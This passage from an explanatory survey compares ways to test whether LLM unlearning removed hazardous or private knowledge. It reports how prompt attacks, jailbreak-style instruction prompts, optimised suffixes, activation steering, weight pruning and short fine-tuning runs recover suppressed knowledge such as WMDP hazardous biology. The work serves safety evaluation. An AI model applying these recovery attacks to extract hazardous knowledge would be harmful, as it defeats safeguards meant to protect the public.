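| Prefer the correct letter to the other three | slightly fewer successes | slightly fewer successes |
| Prefer the correct letter to every other token | far fewer | far fewer |
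| Write the correct answer | fewer | more |

By the last definition, NPO made the hazardous answers easier to extract. But by another summary of the same task, the median ratio of answer length to prompt length, it made extraction harder. NPO lowered that ratio from 2.5 to 1.58, though RMU had a larger effect. The two summaries disagree about whether NPO helped at all, but they don't clearly reverse the order of RMU and NPO. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a table of leakage in every format, which would at least make such disagreements visible.

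### Does one kind of attack predict another?

If all attacks succeeded on the same models, a tester would need to run only one. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how far this is true. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, saved each model at eight points during unlearning, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting its least important weights or fine-tuning it.

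The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, in percent, for the best version from each method.

| Method | Plain question | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
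| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Only TAR held up against tampering, and it left a model that often struggled to write fluently. One attack consisted of a single training step on 64 texts about general biology, and it raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. (The paper describes its fine-tuning attacks as lasting at most 16 steps, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.)

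Across the 65 models, correlations between the success rates of different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. A model that resists one prompt attack will usually resist the others, so a tester learns little by adding another similar one. Tampering attacks correlated less with prompt attacks and with each other. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and result, from 0.77 to 0.83.

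The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

Feng and colleagues cite Che and colleagues when they call fine-tuning an upper bound on other attacks. Strictly, only the best possible change to the weights is an upper bound, and nobody knows how to find it. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning matched or beat the other attacks with a few exceptions, all in versions of one model. Most of their 65 models come in groups of eight from the same unlearning run, so they are less independent than 65 separate runs would be. Some of the fine-tuning used hazardous biology papers, so part of its advantage could come from new knowledge the models learned from those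 papers.

Jang and colleagues' results provide a rough outside check. Their irrelevant Hindi text raised an ELM version of Llama 3 to 54.7%, while the best of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks raised ELM only to 38%. The two groups may have used different ELM models, but a tester who relied on those five attacks could have missed a much stronger one that needs no optimisation. The fine-tuning result for ELM, 71%, is higher than the Hindi text result, so it would still have worked as an upper bound.

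Predictions were worse for a different set of questions. The institute has its own test of hazardous biology, and scores on it correlate with WMDP scores at 0.64. Once Che and colleagues allowed for that correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict their success on the institute's test. The exceptions were deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

### Testing the scores themselves

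A protocol also includes a score, which researchers can test on models whose history they know. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores this way in *OpenUnlearning*, using TOFU's largest forget set and a Llama model with one billion parameters. They wanted scores to be faithful and robust.

A faithful score is higher for models that learned the facts than for models that didn't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget set in various forms, such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. Faithfulness is the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random model from the second. A score that can't distinguish the two groups would get 0.5.

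A robust score doesn't report forgetting that a small change to the model undoes. The researchers took about 400 unlearned models and kept those that were still useful and had, according to the score in question, forgotten. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits, or retrained the models on the forget set. With $m$ for the score, where higher means more knowledge, the two measures are

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\text{retain model's gain}}{\text{unlearned model's gain}},\,1\right).$$

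If rounding doubles a score from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q$ is 0.5. If retraining raises the unlearned model's score by 0.4 and the retain model's by 0.2, $R$ is also 0.5. The overall result is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

| Score | Faithfulness | Rounding ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
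| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE with a paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
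| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength came first. It measures how much of the answer the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. If a model needs the six words "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in" before it adds "Kuwait City, Kuwait", the score, counted in words, is $1 - 6/9 = 0.33$. Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. Both tests give the model part of the answer, which may explain why they do well. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning often suppresses an answer's opening phrase more than the fact that follows it, and these tests can detect that fact even if the model no longer produces the opening on its own.

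Membership inference uses a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. These scores separated the two groups of models well, but rounding often reversed the result.

The 60 models in the faithfulness test either learned the facts or never saw them, and none learned the facts and then had them suppressed. A high faithfulness value therefore shows that a score can detect ordinary knowledge, but not that it can detect suppressed knowledge. The robustness measures fill this gap in the ranking only for rounding and relearning. The results also come from a single small model that acquired its facts in fine-tuning, and Dorna and colleagues say their findings need to be extended to other setups.

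Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods, combining the four best memorization scores with scores for privacy and general usefulness. SimNPO came first and gradient difference last. But in Rybak and colleagues' prompt search, SimNPO leaked the most and gradient difference the least. Both rankings can be right, because gradient difference makes the forgotten answers much less likely than a retain model does, which lowers its privacy score but also makes the answers harder to extract. Dorna and colleagues also report that combining their own scores in another way produced a very different order.

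### Batteries of tests

One response to these disagreements is to run many tests on the same model. In an early example from 2024, Lynch and colleagues ran eight kinds of test on the Harry Potter model, including the linear probes. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarize the study's result as a persistent similarity in the models' internal representations.

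Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a broader set of tests, covering the same Harry Potter model, TOFU, and RWKU's famous people, with six unlearning algorithms. Five audits change the prompt. In the sixth, they add noise to the person's name, measure how this shifts the model's activations, and apply that shift while the model writes its answer. The table shows word overlap with the correct answer for four of the models and four of the audits.

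| Model | Before unlearning | Plain question | Told to obey every instruction | Given related questions and answers | Optimised suffix | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained to refuse questions on 30 people | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent on 30 people | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2, gradient ascent on two TOFU authors | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
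| Llama 2, Harry Potter | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Instructing the models to obey undid the refusal training completely but made the gradient-ascent models answer worse. Changing the activations recovered the most information from the gradient-ascent models and little from the model trained to refuse. Used alone, the two audits would have ranked the refusal-trained and gradient-ascent models in opposite orders.

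Adding more audits to the battery also can't fix an error in the score they all use, which is word overlap. For 17 of the 24 models that unlearned RWKU's famous people, word overlap on plain questions was already higher than for the original model. Training a model to forget people is unlikely to teach it more about them, so the score probably rose because the models phrased their answers differently.

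*TamperBench* (2026) is a standardised toolkit for testing safety guardrails with both fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks. After each attack, it measures the model's general ability as well as its harmful replies. It doesn't test forgetting, but tests of forgetting could use the same design.

### Returning to the state before exposure

Most of these tests check for knowledge that should be gone. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a model has regained the knowledge it had before it was trained on a text, as it should if the text no longer influences it.

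Researchers tested Llama 3 8B on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and it got about 66% right. They trained it on 3,000 passages that GPT-4 had written around false versions of these facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. In one experiment, each passage combined five false facts about one person with four true facts about unrelated subjects, and accuracy fell to 45.7%. They then made the model unlearn the passages, without showing it any of the true answers.

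The table shows, in percentages, the resulting accuracy and what happened to the model's answers to questions it had answered correctly only before it read the passages. The second method trains the model to make different predictions on the passages than it did before unlearning.

| Method | Accuracy | True answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3 | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |
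| Divergence from earlier predictions | 42.0 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| NPO | 63.4 | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |

On a test that checks only whether the false answer is gone, the three methods would score 88%, 89% and 94% and look similar. RESTOR shows that NPO restored most of the true answers, while gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

NPO did not use the true answers during unlearning, so the model must have retained them through the false training. This is another case of spurious forgetting. The setup may have made recovery easier than it would be in practice, because the false training and the unlearning both changed the same kind of small add-on to the model. Recovery failed in a harder version, in which Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in ordinary encyclopedia passages with those of five of the people. Accuracy on these five fell from 67% to 31%, and none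 of the methods raised it above 33%.

RESTOR scores the model's answers and output probabilities, so it doesn't test for removal either. A model that gives the true birthplace could pass while its weights still contain the false one.

### When only prompts matter

Not every developer should have to run all of these tests. If a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, its customers can only send prompts. Fine-tuning restored the score of a model treated with Representation Rerouting to 66%, but the best prompt attack reached only 28%, and Hindi filler made no difference in Jang and colleagues' experiments. That may be good enough for a company that aims to prevent misuse through prompts, yet the model would fail a fine-tuning test because of an attack that no customer can carry out.

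This argument holds only while access stays the same. Someone may steal the weights, or the company may later publish them or sell fine-tuning. The argument also doesn't address a legal duty to delete personal data, if that duty applies to the weights, and it doesn't justify weak tests of prompts. Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that add to the prompt instead of changing the weights, and the methods' Forget Quality fell to nearly zero as the forget set grew.

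The compute needed for several tests is a weaker objection, because some of the most revealing tests are among those that need the least. Che and colleagues count 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes through the model to develop a prompt with one gradient-guided search, and no more than 16 for a fine-tuning attack. Feng and colleagues used about 800 hours of processor time on the experiments that included the search for short prompts, and about 20 on the fine-tuning and prefix attacks. One controlled recovery is enough to refute a claim that knowledge was removed, so a tester can start with rounding the model's weights and a short fine-tuning run, and stop if either succeeds. The control often takes the most compute, especially if it requires a retain model for knowledge from the original training.

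### Matching the tests to the claim

The tests a developer needs depend on what the developer wants to claim. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model on its staff records, which include a random eight-digit badge number for each person, and 300 former employees ask it to delete their numbers. The company runs an unlearning method, then fine-tunes a second copy of the starting model without these 300 people as a retain model. Random numbers are almost impossible to guess, and because each belongs to a different person, questions about them are closer to independent than those in the TOFU benchmark. To support a claim that the numbers were removed rather than hidden, the company also builds a model that deliberately hides them.

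| Claim | Tests | Controls | Imagined result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not leak the numbers in ordinary use | Ask for each number in several wordings and in the languages the staff use, with the service's own sampling settings, and check the written answers | Put the same questions to the original model and the retain model | Original model reveals 291 of 300, retain model 0, unlearned model 0 | The leak rate for people and questions like these is below 1%, at 95% confidence |
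| It resists prompts | Add role-play and other framings, irrelevant filler, repeated sampling, and an automated search with a fixed number of attempts | Run the same attacks on the retain model and the hiding model, and keep the numbers from whatever writes the prompts | Hiding model reveals 240, retain model 0, unlearned model 0 | These attacks find nothing, although they usually find hidden numbers |
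| The numbers are absent from the weights | Round the weights to 4 bits; separately, retrain on 150 of the numbers and ask for the other 150 | Treat the original model and the retain model in the same way, and check general ability before and after | After retraining, the unlearned model reveals 60 of the other 150, retain model 0 | The claim is false |

The company can publish the first two conclusions, with the details of the tests, but it can't say that it has deleted the numbers from the model. Even if retraining had recovered none of them, the company could report only that rounding and retraining had found nothing, and how often the same tests find numbers in the model that hides them.
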